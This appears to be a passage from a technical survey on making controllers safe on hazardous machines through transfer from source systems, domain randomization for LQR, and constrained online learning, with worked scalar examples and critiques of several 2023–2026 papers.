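A program can look for inputs that make the target reproduce the source's motion, instead of reusing the source's inputs. An *inverse dynamics model* maps a desired next state to the input that produces it. In *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024) train a neural network as such a model and transfer a proof of safety along with the controller.

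The proof on the source takes the form of a *barrier certificate*, a function V(x) that is at most −η at the permitted starting states and above η at the unsafe ones. Under the source's controller, V falls by at least η at every step. If the target's next state is close enough to the source's, V cannot rise on the target, so the state never reaches the unsafe region. The program checks the match on a grid, and the proof carries over if

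L_V(L·s/2 + E) ≤ η

where E is the largest mismatch at the grid points, s the spacing of the grid, L a constant that limits how much the mismatch can grow between grid points, and L_V the Lipschitz constant of V.

One of the three test systems is a linear drone with four states and two inputs. The target has the same A but the opposite sign of B. At a sampling time of 0.01 seconds, the two versions of B differ by only about 0.02 in norm, but no linear gain stabilises both systems. The source's controller steers the target into the unsafe set. The network learns to reverse the inputs, and the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.055, below η = 0.1. Training took two minutes, compared with about six hours to compute a new certificate.

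In all three tests, the source and target systems differ only in ways that the inputs can offset. The other two tests use an inverted pendulum with a different mass and length, and a motor with a different resistance and inductance. In both, the changed terms appear in the same equation as the input. If a changed term were in an equation without an input, the target could not reproduce the source's next state, for the same reason that the cart could not follow the componentwise barrier map. E would then stay large, and the program would not find a controller that passes the check.

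In *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations*, Nadali, Zhong and colleagues (2024) aim for a transfer method that works for any source controller and any task. One network learns which pairs of source and target states count as related. A second network converts each source input into a target input that keeps the pair related. If the theorem's conditions hold, the outputs of the two systems always stay within a chosen distance of each other. The target is then safe if the source controller keeps the source that much farther from the unsafe set. A simulation of the source has to run alongside the target during operation. In simulated tests, the chosen distance was 0.02 for a vehicle, where training took 20 minutes, and 0.05 for a double pendulum, where it took 12 hours.

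Both theorems are flawed as published because their conditions require a quantity to keep changing by a fixed amount indefinitely. A continuous function on a bounded set can't keep falling by a fixed η. The network that recognises related pairs gives a score between 0 and 1, but in the vehicle test that score would have to rise by 0.3 from any value of 0.8 or more. Weaker conditions would be enough for both arguments. For the barrier certificate, it is enough that V is at most −η after any step from a state where V is at most zero.

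In both methods, the program measures the mismatch, while the engineer supplies or estimates the Lipschitz constants. If those constants are too low, a dangerous mismatch could go undetected between two grid points. The measurements must also cover the whole state space. For the drone, a grid with a spacing of 0.2 has about 810,000 points, most of them in the unsafe region. Nobody could collect such data on the hazardous machine, so both methods need an accurate simulator of the target.

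## Training on many simulated variants

Domain randomization doesn't require a stated mismatch bound, but someone must choose the range of simulated variants on which the controller trains. Its users reason that a controller that works on every plausible variant should also work on the real machine, which is presumably close to one of them.

Roboticists have used the method widely since 2017. They typically vary masses, dimensions and scaling factors, as Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) explain in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*. For robots with cameras, they typically also vary textures and lighting.

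For linear systems, let J(K; A, B) be the long-run LQR cost per time step of the gain K on the system (A, B), with random noise acting at every step. Domain randomization looks for the gain that minimises the average

J_DR(K) = E[J(K; A, B)]

over the chosen distribution of A and B. In practice a program usually averages over M sampled systems instead. A single sampled system that K does not stabilise makes the whole average infinite.

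### One gain for two variants

Suppose the engineer does not know how strong a motor is. The system is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

where b is either 0.5 or 1.5 and w is noise with variance 1. The gain −2.4 is ideal for b = 0.5 in the sense that, without noise, it would bring the state to zero in one step. If b is 1.5, the same gain multiplies the state by −2.4 at every step. Gains between −4.4 and −0.4 stabilise the first variant and gains between about −1.47 and −0.13 the second, so a gain has to lie between −1.47 and −0.4 to stabilise both.

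With Q = R = 1, the cost of a stabilising gain k is (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 + bk)²). Three ways of choosing k give different results:

| Method | Gain | Cost if b = 0.5 | Cost if b = 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the middle value, b = 1 | −0.79 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Lowest average cost | −0.91 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | −1.17 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The first row is an example of *certainty equivalence*, which means designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact. The second is domain randomization, and the third is a form of robust control.

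Training on these variants does not guarantee stability for values of b outside their range. A gain of −1.3 stabilises both variants, but if the real b is 2.0, it multiplies the state by −1.4 at every step. The gain of −0.91 would also stabilise the system at b = 2.0, but its training did not require this.

The range can be widened only so far, because a single gain can stabilise this system across the whole range only if the largest b is less than 11 times the smallest. If the state doubled at every step instead of growing by 20%, the largest b would have to be less than 3 times the smallest. Even within the limit, a wide range worsens performance. If the true b is 1.5, the gain of −0.91 has a control cost about 26% higher than the best gain for that value.

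With one state and an unknown b, a gain that stabilises both ends of the range also stabilises everything between them, but with two or more states it may not. Suppose that under some gain, one variant takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (3x₂, 0) and another takes it to (0, 3x₁). Both reach zero within two steps, but the system halfway between them takes the state to (1.5x₂, 1.5x₁), which grows by 50% a step. If one Lyapunov function decreases for every sampled system, it also decreases for every weighted average of them, so the intermediate systems are stable too. Lacerda and Silva relied on this for their eight extreme cases. A low average cost does not imply that such a function exists.

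A controller with memory could also do better than a fixed gain when b is unknown, because it could apply an input, measure how far the state moves, and estimate b. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves that policy gradient converges for controllers that use a fixed number of past steps.

### How much data each method needs

The range can come from an engineer's judgement or from measurements on the target. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the second case. It assumes N experiments on the target with random Gaussian inputs. Least squares then gives an estimate of A and B, and an ellipsoid around that estimate that contains the true values with high probability.

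Certainty equivalence uses only the estimate. Domain randomization samples systems uniformly from the ellipsoid and minimises their average cost. Robust control looks at the gap between a gain's cost on a system and the best possible cost on that system, and minimises the largest such gap in the ellipsoid. (In the example above, this version of robust control would choose a gain of about −0.9, close to the randomized one.)

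The comparison concerns the excess cost, which is how much more the resulting gain costs on the target than the best gain would. Up to constants, and leaving out terms common to all three methods, the proven bounds are:

| Method | Excess cost for large N | N must exceed a multiple of |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ |
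| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

F measures how much information one experiment gives about the unknown entries of A and B, and H measures how sharply the cost rises when the estimates of those entries are wrong. There are d unknown entries, and P is the Riccati solution for the target. The radius r is how far the systems around the target can spread before the LQR gain for one of them may no longer stabilise the rest.

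With plenty of data, certainty equivalence and domain randomization are equally good in this sense. No method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor, although the proof assumes a target that is stable without control. Their constants differ, since the main term has a factor of 4 for certainty equivalence and at least 40 for randomization. The bound for robust control is never smaller than the trace, because it weights every unknown entry as heavily as the worst one. It still improves on earlier analyses, in which the excess cost fell only as 1/√N. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is less efficient with plenty of data, but have no proof.

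With little data, the ranking of the methods changes. One of their examples has a = 1.05 and b = 1, with only a unknown and R = 1,000 times Q, which penalises inputs heavily. If the estimate of a is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives a gain of −0.0424. The closed loop on the real system is then 1.0076, which is unstable, although the estimate was only 0.04 too low. A robust design for any range of a within 0.3 to 1.8 would have stabilised the system, provided that the range included 1.05. Randomization over values of a from 0.96 to 1.06 would also help, because the average cost would be finite only for gains that stabilise the whole range, which includes the real system. These gains are all below −0.06.

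In the same example, ‖P‖ is about 112. Its fourth power is about 160 million and its tenth power about 3 × 10²⁰, so the bounds are far too loose for an engineer to use when deciding how many experiments to run. They are sufficient but not necessary conditions. The condition on N is even stricter for randomization than for certainty equivalence, so the theory does not show that randomization has an advantage when data is scarce. Such an advantage is hard to prove because a gain with a low average cost could still perform very badly close to the true system.

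Randomization looks better in simulations than in theory. Fujinami and colleagues compared it with robust control and certainty equivalence 500 times on an unstable system with three states. Randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. As the data increased, randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. In 100 trials on a simulated pendulum, randomization also beat certainty equivalence when there was little data.

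Their analysis also helps in choosing the range. The excess cost contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampled systems, so if the range stays wide, part of the excess cost remains however much data is collected. Sampling from the ellipsoid avoids this because the ellipsoid shrinks as N grows.

The main difficulty with a hazardous target is that the N experiments apply random inputs to the real machine before it has a controller, which training elsewhere was supposed to avoid. An engineer who sets the range by judgement avoids the experiments, but has no statistical reason to believe that the range contains the target. The analysis also assumes that the target is linear, while roboticists often use randomization hoping to cover effects missing from their models.

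### Finding the gain with the lowest average cost

For a single system, gradient domination ensures that the slope of the cost is zero only at the best gain. With several systems, the slopes of their costs could cancel at some other gain, and nobody has proved in general that this does not happen. The algorithm that Fujinami and colleagues used in their simulations skips any sampled system that the current gain fails to stabilise, because the cost of that system has no slope. The algorithm has no convergence proof, and it does not ensure that later gains will stabilise the skipped systems.

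*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* gives a proof for sampled systems that are nearly identical. The difference between any two of them, measured by the norm of the difference in [A B], can be at most

1 / (500,000 · max(1, ‖B‖) · tr(P)^5.5)

For scalar systems near a = 1.2 and b = 1, with Q = R = 1, this is about 0.00000005, whereas the two variants in the example differ by 1. The first gain must also stabilise every sampled system at no more than eight times the lowest average cost. The discounting rounds described earlier can produce such a gain. The gap between the sample average and the true average then shrinks as 1/√M.

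In practice, policy gradient seems to work under much weaker conditions. In the same paper's tests on a linearised pendulum, whose mass and length could each be up to 25% above or below their nominal values, the method converged with 10, 20 and 500 sampled systems. Large differences between systems prevented convergence only when no single gain could stabilise them all. The strict condition may therefore be needed only for the proof, though the paper does not settle this.

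Nguyen-Le and Matni draw new systems at every gradient step instead of fixing the sample at the start. They prove that the gain's average cost over the whole distribution comes within any chosen ε of the minimum with high probability, and that the intermediate gains also stabilise the systems. The number of systems drawn at each step has to grow roughly as 1/ε². For the same scalar example, their limit on the differences between systems is about 0.0000002, and they call such conditions very restrictive. The method also needs an initial gain that stabilises every system in the range.

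Nguyen-Le and Matni tested both methods on a pole balanced on a cart, with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Each method had 1,000 trials of 10,000 steps, with eight systems per step. They tuned the step size by hand rather than taking it from the theorem. Training took an average of 33.1 seconds with a fixed sample and 40.5 seconds with new samples, but new samples led to lower costs and much less variation between the final gains. One reason is that eight random lengths have a 43% chance of including no pole shorter than 0.26 metres, so a fixed sample often misses the shortest tenth of the range.

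In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) replace gradient steps with policy iteration. Each round has three parts:

1. For every sampled system, the program computes the value matrix and the long-run covariance of the state under the current gain.
2. Holding these fixed, it solves one linear equation for the gain at which the average slope would be zero.
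3. It moves part of the way towards that gain.

On a single system, policy iteration can take a full step to each new gain without losing stability, but with several systems a full step can destabilise one of them. In the two-variant example, starting from k = −0.45, the equation gives a new gain of about −2.0, which would make the variant with b = 1.5 unstable. Moving a tenth of the way gives −0.6, which stabilises both variants.

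Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie proved that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable, because there are finitely many of them and small changes in the gain cause small changes in the eigenvalues. A small enough step also lowers the average cost in every round. These results require a starting gain that stabilises all the sampled systems, known matrices for each system, and a cost whose slope changes smoothly. Under these conditions, the gains approach points where the slope is zero. Convergence to the best gain at a steady rate also requires gradient domination, which they assume without proof.

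The test used 50 sampled pendulums, again with mass and length within 25% of nominal. From one starting gain, policy iteration moved almost straight to the optimum, while policy gradient and a method based on semidefinite programming took less direct paths. From another starting gain, near the edge of the set of stabilising gains, policy iteration first moved away from the edge and then towards the optimum. The stability result covers the 50 sampled pendulums, so stability for a real pendulum with a different mass or length still needs a separate argument.

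### From a low average cost to safety

*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* also describes a test on a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The pendulum's estimated mass and length, 0.05 kg and 0.2 m, were far above the true values of 0.024 kg and 0.129 m. The randomized design covered masses from 0.02 to 0.08 kg and lengths from 0.1 to 0.3 m. A run succeeded if the pendulum stayed upright for ten seconds while the arm stayed within 90 degrees of the centre.

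The randomized gain succeeded in nine runs out of ten. The certainty-equivalence gain, which reacted about 13% less to the pendulum's angle, never succeeded. It kept the pendulum upright in nine runs, but the arm turned too far. This is good evidence that randomization helps when estimates are poor. However, the real mass was only just inside the range, and a range of 50% either side of the estimate would have missed it. In the randomized gain's one failed run, the pendulum stayed upright but the arm went beyond its limit, which the training objective did not include.

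If the average cost over the sampled systems is finite, the gain stabilises each of them, but the state may still leave the safe set on some or all of them. A badly controlled variant can also go unnoticed in the average, because the cost on one of M systems can be almost M times the average.

The usual Gaussian noise model rules out forward invariance. The noise is unbounded, so on every variant the state will eventually leave any bounded safe set. How often it leaves depends on the variant. In the two-variant example, suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. With the gain of −0.91, the state is outside the safe set in about one step in 1,200 if b is 0.5, and about one step in 1.2 million if b is 1.5.

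With bounded disturbances, safety becomes a condition that the engineer can check. If disturbances are at most 0.3, the state stays in the safe set as long as

|1.2 + bk| + 0.3 ≤ 1

for both values of b. This holds for gains between about −1.27 and −1. The gain with the lowest average cost, −0.91, is not among them. A gain of −1 is, and its average cost is only about 2% higher, so safety would be cheap here if somebody asked for it.

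Giving more weight to expensive variants is not a substitute for the condition. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* suggests minimising the *entropic risk*

(1/t) log E[exp(tJ)]

which approaches the average cost as t goes to zero and the worst-case cost as t goes to infinity. In the example, t = 1 gives a gain of about −1.03, which is safe for disturbances of up to 0.3. But for disturbances of up to 0.4 the only safe gain is −1.2, and even minimising the worst-case cost leads to −1.17.

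To prove safety, the design would therefore have to impose the safety constraint on each variant separately. For systems with several states, this means finding one set, such as an ellipse, that lies inside the safe set and is forward invariant for every variant despite the disturbances and actuator limits. A proof that uses a single Lyapunov function for the extreme variants also covers the systems between them.

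Testing the finished gain on new samples gives a weaker, statistical result. If 300 new variants are all stable and stay safe for the length of the test, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the variants in the simulator's distribution would fail the same test. To apply any of these results to the hazardous machine, the engineer still has to show that its A and B lie within the range.

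## Learning on the hazardous system under constraints

Training a controller elsewhere requires information about the target that the source cannot supply. A change of coordinates requires the target's A and B, a mismatch bound requires a large enough ε, and domain randomization requires a range that includes the real machine. Measurements on the target can supply this information and are sometimes the only way to get it. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Benjamin Schiffer and Lucas Janson give the example of a drone whose dynamics depend on weather that nobody knows in advance. A program that learns on the drone can keep improving its model without waiting for somebody to correct errors in a simulator.

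Trials on the target system are dangerous, so the constraint has to hold from the first step. An engineer who knows enough to build a useful simulator often knows enough to write a crude but safe controller, and small deviations from the inputs it chooses can reveal A and B while it runs.

### What the program must know at the start

Schiffer and Janson study a system with one state and one input,

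x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t)

where a and b are unknown and w is random noise. As an example, let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1 and let w be uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the cost is x² + 10u² per step. The program cannot choose the noise, so it has to keep the expected next state, ax + bu, between −0.6 and 0.6.

With Gaussian noise, no controller can guarantee that the state stays within its limits, but an engineer can still constrain the expected next state tightly enough to make a violation unlikely. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the chance of leaving |x| ≤ 1 at any time in 10,000 steps may be at most 5%, keeping the expected next state within about 0.54 of zero is enough, though a longer run needs a tighter limit.

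The program starts with three pieces of knowledge:

- It has a range for a and a range for b that contain the true values.
- It has an initial controller that keeps the expected next state inside the limits, with a little room to spare, from every state that is likely to occur.
- It knows the distribution of the noise and the length of the run, T.

Suppose the engineer knows that a is between 1.1 and 1.3 and b is between 0.9 and 1.1. From x = 1, the controller u = −1.2x gives an expected next state between −0.22 and 0.22 for any values in these ranges. That leaves 0.38 before the limit, so the program can add random probes of up to 0.34 to the input without risk. In the earlier example with an unknown sign, no initial controller of this kind exists.

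### Clipping a linear controller

For the example system, the unconstrained LQR gain is −0.488, which is unsafe because it takes the state from 1 to an expected 0.71. Among linear controllers that are always safe, the optimal one has a gain of −0.6, but it uses more input than necessary except at states near the boundary.

A *truncated linear controller* applies a linear gain where that is safe. Elsewhere, it applies the input that puts the expected next state exactly on the limit. In the example, u = −0.488x is safe up to x = 0.843, and above that the controller switches to u = 0.6 − 1.2x.

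The best truncated controller costs at most 5% less here than the best safe linear one. The difference can be much larger with Gaussian noise, because the state can then take any value and the only safe linear gain is −1.2, which makes the expected next state zero. This gain has a cost per step of 15.4 times the noise variance, compared with 6.9 times for the unconstrained LQR gain. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the limit is still 0.6, the truncated version of the LQR gain clips in only about 0.3% of steps, so its cost stays close to 6.9 times the variance.

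### Free exploration

Schiffer and Janson's 2024 algorithm begins with a warm-up, in which it runs the initial controller and adds a small random perturbation to the input at each step. It then works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each round, it estimates a and b by least squares, computes a bound on the error, and finds the best controller for the estimated system. During the round, it clips every input so that the expected next state stays within the limits for all values of a and b inside the error bound.

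This caution requires extra input, in proportion to the error bound. If the estimates are right but the error bound is 0.02, the program has to apply −0.633 at x = 1, where −0.6 would have been enough.

This explains the regret rate. N warm-up steps have a cost proportional to N and leave an error of about 1/√N. The remaining steps each have an extra cost proportional to that error, so the total is roughly

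N + T/√N

which is smallest when N is about T^(2/3). The regret then also grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Without a constraint, the extra cost per step is proportional to the squared error, so the total is N + T/N, and the regret grows only as √T.

Schiffer and Janson showed that the constraint itself can restore the better rate. A program that always applies u = kx cannot separate a from b, because the data only reveal the sum a + kb. That is why learning programs normally add probes. A truncated controller follows a different rule near the boundary. In the example, the data from small states show that

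a − 0.488b = 0.712

and the data from x = 1, where the input is −0.6, show that

a − 0.6b = 0.6

Together these give b = 1 and a = 1.2. Schiffer and Janson call this effect "free exploration", because the inputs that keep the system safe also provide the missing information. If clipping happens in a fixed share of steps, the error after t steps falls as 1/√t without further probes, and the regret grows as √T.

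Clipping is frequent only if the noise is large enough. The 2024 theorem for the √T rate requires that a single disturbance be able to move the state from the lower limit into the region where the upper limit forces clipping. Gaussian noise always meets this condition when the limits are fixed. In the example, the disturbance would have to be at least 1.2, which is three times the largest possible value, so only the T^(2/3) rate applies.

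In 2025, Schiffer and Janson removed this condition for truncated linear controllers. After a warm-up of √T steps, their new algorithm checks whether the noise can push the state into the clipping region over several steps. If it can, as in the example, the algorithm relies on free exploration. If it can't, or only just can, the algorithm uses the unconstrained LQR gain for the estimated system and corrects it when necessary. Corrections then happen in at most about a T^(−1/4) fraction of steps, and each adds about T^(−1/4) to the regret, so over T steps they add about √T. The regret is therefore of order √T for any subgaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a Gaussian. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because a problem with very loose limits is the ordinary LQR, where √T is the best possible rate.

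### What regret means for a plant

A plant that updates its input once a minute takes about two years to complete a million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret of order √T over that period is a total extra cost of 1,000 units, or 0.001 per step, while regret of order T^(2/3) is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per step. To halve the average extra cost per step, the plant has to run four times as long at the √T rate and eight times as long at the T^(2/3) rate.

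However, the rates can't be used to predict the cost of an actual run. One lemma in the 2025 proof requires the error in a and b to be below 1/(log T)^46. The warm-up leaves an error of about T^(−1/4), which is that small only in runs of more than about 10^570 steps. The safety proof doesn't need this lemma because it uses the error bounds and the clipping.

Low regret also means only that the program does nearly as well as the best controller in a chosen class. Schiffer and Janson left open whether any algorithm can achieve √T regret, or even T^(2/3), against the best of all safe controllers.

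Much less has been proved for systems with more than one state variable. Earlier algorithms achieve T^(2/3) regret in higher dimensions, but only for bounded noise and compared with the best safe linear controller. Schiffer and Janson expect their own T^(2/3) result to extend to higher dimensions, but leave open whether √T regret is possible there for every noise distribution. These systems are harder because one with fewer inputs than state variables may be unable to return to the safe set in one step. For example, after a gust pushes a cart towards a buffer, the brake changes the velocity first and the position only later. If the noise is unbounded, it is unclear how to define safety for such a system. Schiffer and Janson also leave limits on the input to future work.

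### Learning in barrier coordinates

Mahmud and colleagues also learn on the target while it runs, and they assume that A and B are known. They learn the controller in barrier coordinates, using an actor and a critic that each have their own adjustable weights.

Learning methods of this kind usually require *persistence of excitation*, meaning that the inputs must keep the machine moving in enough different ways. Mahmud and colleagues replace most of that movement with calculation. They use the model to compute, at any state, how far the critic's estimate is from satisfying the equation for the optimal cost. The program evaluates this error at many states without the machine having to visit them, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

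The simulation uses a linear model of an F-16's pitch motion. The three states are the angle of attack, the pitch rate and the elevator angle, and each has to stay between −0.1 and 0.1 (radians for the angles, radians per second for the pitch rate). A sensor measures only the angle of attack. The program used 125 imagined states, and during learning the aircraft's states stayed inside the limits and approached zero.

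The simulation is a weak test of safety because the aircraft model would have stayed inside the limits without any control. At each face of the box, the model's dynamics push the state back inwards. The simulation does show that learning did not make an already safe system unsafe.

The theorem is local. It guarantees that the state stays bounded and ends up near zero if the gains are large enough and the starting state and weights are good enough. In simulation, Mahmud and colleagues found the method sensitive to the initial guesses. On a hazardous machine, a good first guess is therefore part of the prior knowledge the method needs, like the initial controller of Schiffer and Janson.

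### Mixing a safe controller with a performance controller

Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, use two controllers. An RL algorithm learns one for performance and ignores the constraint. The other is a safe controller that they design from recorded data. At each step the machine receives

u = φu_safe + (1 − φ)u_RL

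where the program chooses the smallest φ between 0 and 1 that keeps the next state in a safe set with a probability of at least 1 − ε. When the RL input is already safe, φ is 0.

In the scalar example, let the safe controller be u = −1.2x and the RL controller be u = −0.488x. At x = 1, they give expected next states of 0 and 0.71. The limit is 0.6, so φ is 0.16 and the input is −0.6. A truncated controller would apply the same input. With several inputs, the two methods can differ because the program only searches along the line between u_safe and u_RL.

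The safe controller does not need separate estimates of A and B. Let the columns of X₀ be the recorded states, those of U₀ the inputs, and those of X₁ the states that followed. Without noise, X₁ = AX₀ + BU₀. If a matrix G satisfies X₀G = I, and the gain is K = U₀G, then

X₁G = A + BK

so the data give the closed loop directly. Noise in the data adds an error that grows with the size of G, and Esmaeili and colleagues therefore choose G to keep that error small. They design several gains, each with its own ellipsoid, and the safe set is the convex hull of the ellipsoids, which can fill more of a polygon than one ellipsoid can.

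The mixing still requires B, because the program has to predict the effect of inputs that differ from the safe controller's. Esmaeili and colleagues assume an approximate B with a known uncertainty. The data also have to come from the target before the safe controller exists, and collecting them needs its own safety argument.

The main test has two states:

x₁(t+1) = 0.2895x₁(t) − 0.0001x₂(t) + w₁(t)

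x₂(t+1) = −1.6012x₁(t) + 0.0295x₂(t) + u(t) + w₂(t)

Esmaeili and colleagues ran each controller 100 times with different noise:

| Controller | Expected cost | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 136,270 | 0 |
| Safe only | 137,360 | 100 |
| Mixed | 136,520 | 100 |

The mixed controller was safe in every run, and its control cost was only 0.2% higher than the unsafe controller's. But the difference could hardly have been much larger in this test, because the cost function gives x₁ a weight of 100 and x₂ a weight of 0.01, and the input has almost no effect on x₁.

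A single linear gain works for this safe set, although the older design method failed to find it. Esmaeili and colleagues report that there is no such gain, which would justify the more complicated design, but the controller u = 1.6012x₁ − 0.0295x₂ brings x₂ to zero in one step, apart from noise, and takes every state in the polygon to a point less than 40% of the way from zero to the boundary.

In a second simulation, a car had to keep within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane at about 100 km/h. The performance controller drifted too far, but the mixed controller stayed within the limit in 100 runs. The first test used a finished performance controller, so it does not show how the mixture behaves with the erratic inputs of a controller early in its learning.

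The probability 1 − ε applies to a single step, so if ε is 0.01, the guarantee for a run of 100 steps is only 37%. In practice the method is more conservative than this suggests, because it uses a margin that is valid for any noise with the given variance. For ε = 0.05 the margin is 4.4 standard deviations, although 1.6 would be enough for Gaussian noise.

### Filtering unsafe inputs

A safety filter, which makes the smallest change to an input that keeps the system safe, needs only one learned controller. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, the check uses a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. The filter requires

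h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. The system may approach the boundary, but in each step it can use up at most a share η of its remaining distance.

Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) without noise, the distance to the upper limit is h = 1 − x, and η = 0.5. At x = 0.8 the remaining distance is 0.2, so the next state can be at most 0.9 and the input at most −0.06. If the learner proposes 0.3, the filter applies −0.06 instead, but it leaves a proposal of −0.4 unchanged. If the model's prediction could be wrong by up to 0.05, the largest permitted input falls to −0.11.

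The filter in the paper learns the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a margin of error. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

A filter alone can slow learning. If it always steers a car around an obstacle, the learner may keep updating a policy that would drive into the obstacle. The paper's method therefore adds earlier corrections to the learner's next proposal, so that learning continues from what the machine actually did. In a simulated pendulum test, the filter intervened at the edge of the safe region at first but had stopped by the last round.

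The filtered learners never left the safe region in the pendulum test, even though the model's mass and length were both 40% too high. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state, and with these errors a torque has 2.7 times the effect the model predicts.

The paper's other test is closer to a linear system. A program controlled the fourth car in a line of five and had to keep it at least two metres from its neighbours. With the filter, neither of the two learning algorithms violated this limit, while almost all trials without it had collisions. One of the algorithms never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but the filter still kept the car safe, so safety did not depend on successful learning.

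The filter needs a safe set that the available inputs can always keep forward invariant, which can be difficult to find. The strip between the cart's buffers, for example, does not qualify. When no input meets the condition, the filter allows the smallest possible shortfall. If the shortfall never exceeds 0.02 and η is 0.5, the state can go up to 0.04 beyond the boundary, as measured by h.

Esmaeili and colleagues object that filters look only one step ahead, so they can intervene often or leave the system stuck at an unwanted resting point. Their φ also depends on one step, but it moves the input towards a controller that already has a plan for returning the system to zero.

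### Starting elsewhere and finishing on the target

Some schemes train a controller on a risk-free source system and let it continue learning on the hazardous target. Wang, Xiao and Wu (2024) restrict this later learning to a *control invariant set*, so that from every state a trial reaches, the available inputs can still keep the system in the set.

For x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with inputs of at most 0.15 in magnitude, the largest set inside |x| ≤ 1 in which the controller can always keep the state is |x| ≤ 0.75. At a state of 0.5, the learner can try any input and stay in this set. At 0.7, it has to choose an input between −0.15 and −0.09, which is a fifth of the full range. The learner therefore has the most freedom where mistakes are easiest to correct. Computing the set requires the hazardous system's dynamics and actuator limits, or reliable bounds on them.

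A pre-trained guide can also protect the learner. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train the guide in a controlled environment where violating the constraints does no harm. The target task is unknown during this training. They reward the guide for moving to distant states while keeping the safety cost low, because a guide that stood still would be safe but would collect no useful data.

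On the target system, the guide collects the first data, and a student learns the actual task from that data. While the student is still unreliable, training pushes it to imitate the guide, and this influence fades as the student becomes safer.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe on the source is also safe on the target. They assume that the source and target have the same inputs, that the target's safety limit is no stricter, and that every policy has the same expected safety cost on both. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, but a wrong friction coefficient can violate the last one. Zubia and colleagues designed their more robust guide for that situation. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only the guide, not the student that later takes over.

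Safety here means that the expected total cost of a run does not exceed a limit. If each step outside the safe set adds 1 to the cost and the limit is 5, a policy can spend five steps outside in every run and still count as safe. A limit of 0.05 is much closer to the usual meaning of safety because, without discounting, the chance of ever leaving the set is then at most 5%.

*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) starts from a controller that already works but performs poorly. At each step, the program uses the learner's input if the critic's value for it is clearly above the best so far in that run. Otherwise, it uses the learner's input with probability pλ^s, where s is the number of steps since the run began, and the old controller's input the rest of the time. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.99, this probability falls from 50%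 to 18% after 100 steps, so the old controller usually finishes the run. Between runs, p and λ rise until both equal 1 and the learner works alone.

Bolychev and colleagues give lower bounds on the probability that the final controller reaches its goal and stays there. They state that the method does not guarantee that constraints hold. A cart could therefore settle at zero and meet their condition even if it first passed a position where the real machine has a buffer.

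### What prior knowledge is worth

Prior knowledge also determines how fast a program can learn safely. In the scalar example, let the engineer know a and b to within ±s of 1.2 and 1. The initial controller u = −1.2x leaves room for probes of size

(0.6 − 2.2s) / (1 + s)

at every safe state. The number of steps needed to estimate b to within a standard error of 0.01 is inversely proportional to the square of the probe size. The extra cost in the last column is relative to the unconstrained LQR gain, and the unit is the cost of one ordinary step with that gain.

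| Initial uncertainty s | Largest safe probe | Steps to learn b | Extra cost, in ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 4,500 | 43,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 30,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 330,000 | 450,000 |

At s = 0.27 the program has no room to probe at the boundary, although it could still probe when the state is near zero. Halving the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.1 before switching on the machine cuts the number of learning steps by 85%. Halving it again saves far fewer steps, and most of the remaining steps come from the probes themselves.

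A transferred controller could be the initial controller in such a scheme, but it must both be safe on the source and leave room for errors and probes near the boundary. The earlier transferred controller for the scalar plant, with k = 2, does not leave this room, since it failed under a 20% model error.

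## How much must be known about the hazardous system

No controller can be safe on the target system unless the engineer knows something about that system in advance. Schiffer and Janson point out that if A and B could be anything and the noise is Gaussian, every first input breaks the safety limits for some A and B. The methods differ mainly in the prior knowledge they assume.

| Approach | What the engineer knows about the target's A and B | Controller needed at the start | Safe set known | Actuator limits included |
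|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change of coordinates | Their values | One that stabilises the source | Yes | In the 2026 version |
| Bounded mismatch with a few target samples | They lie within ε of the source's | None | No | No |
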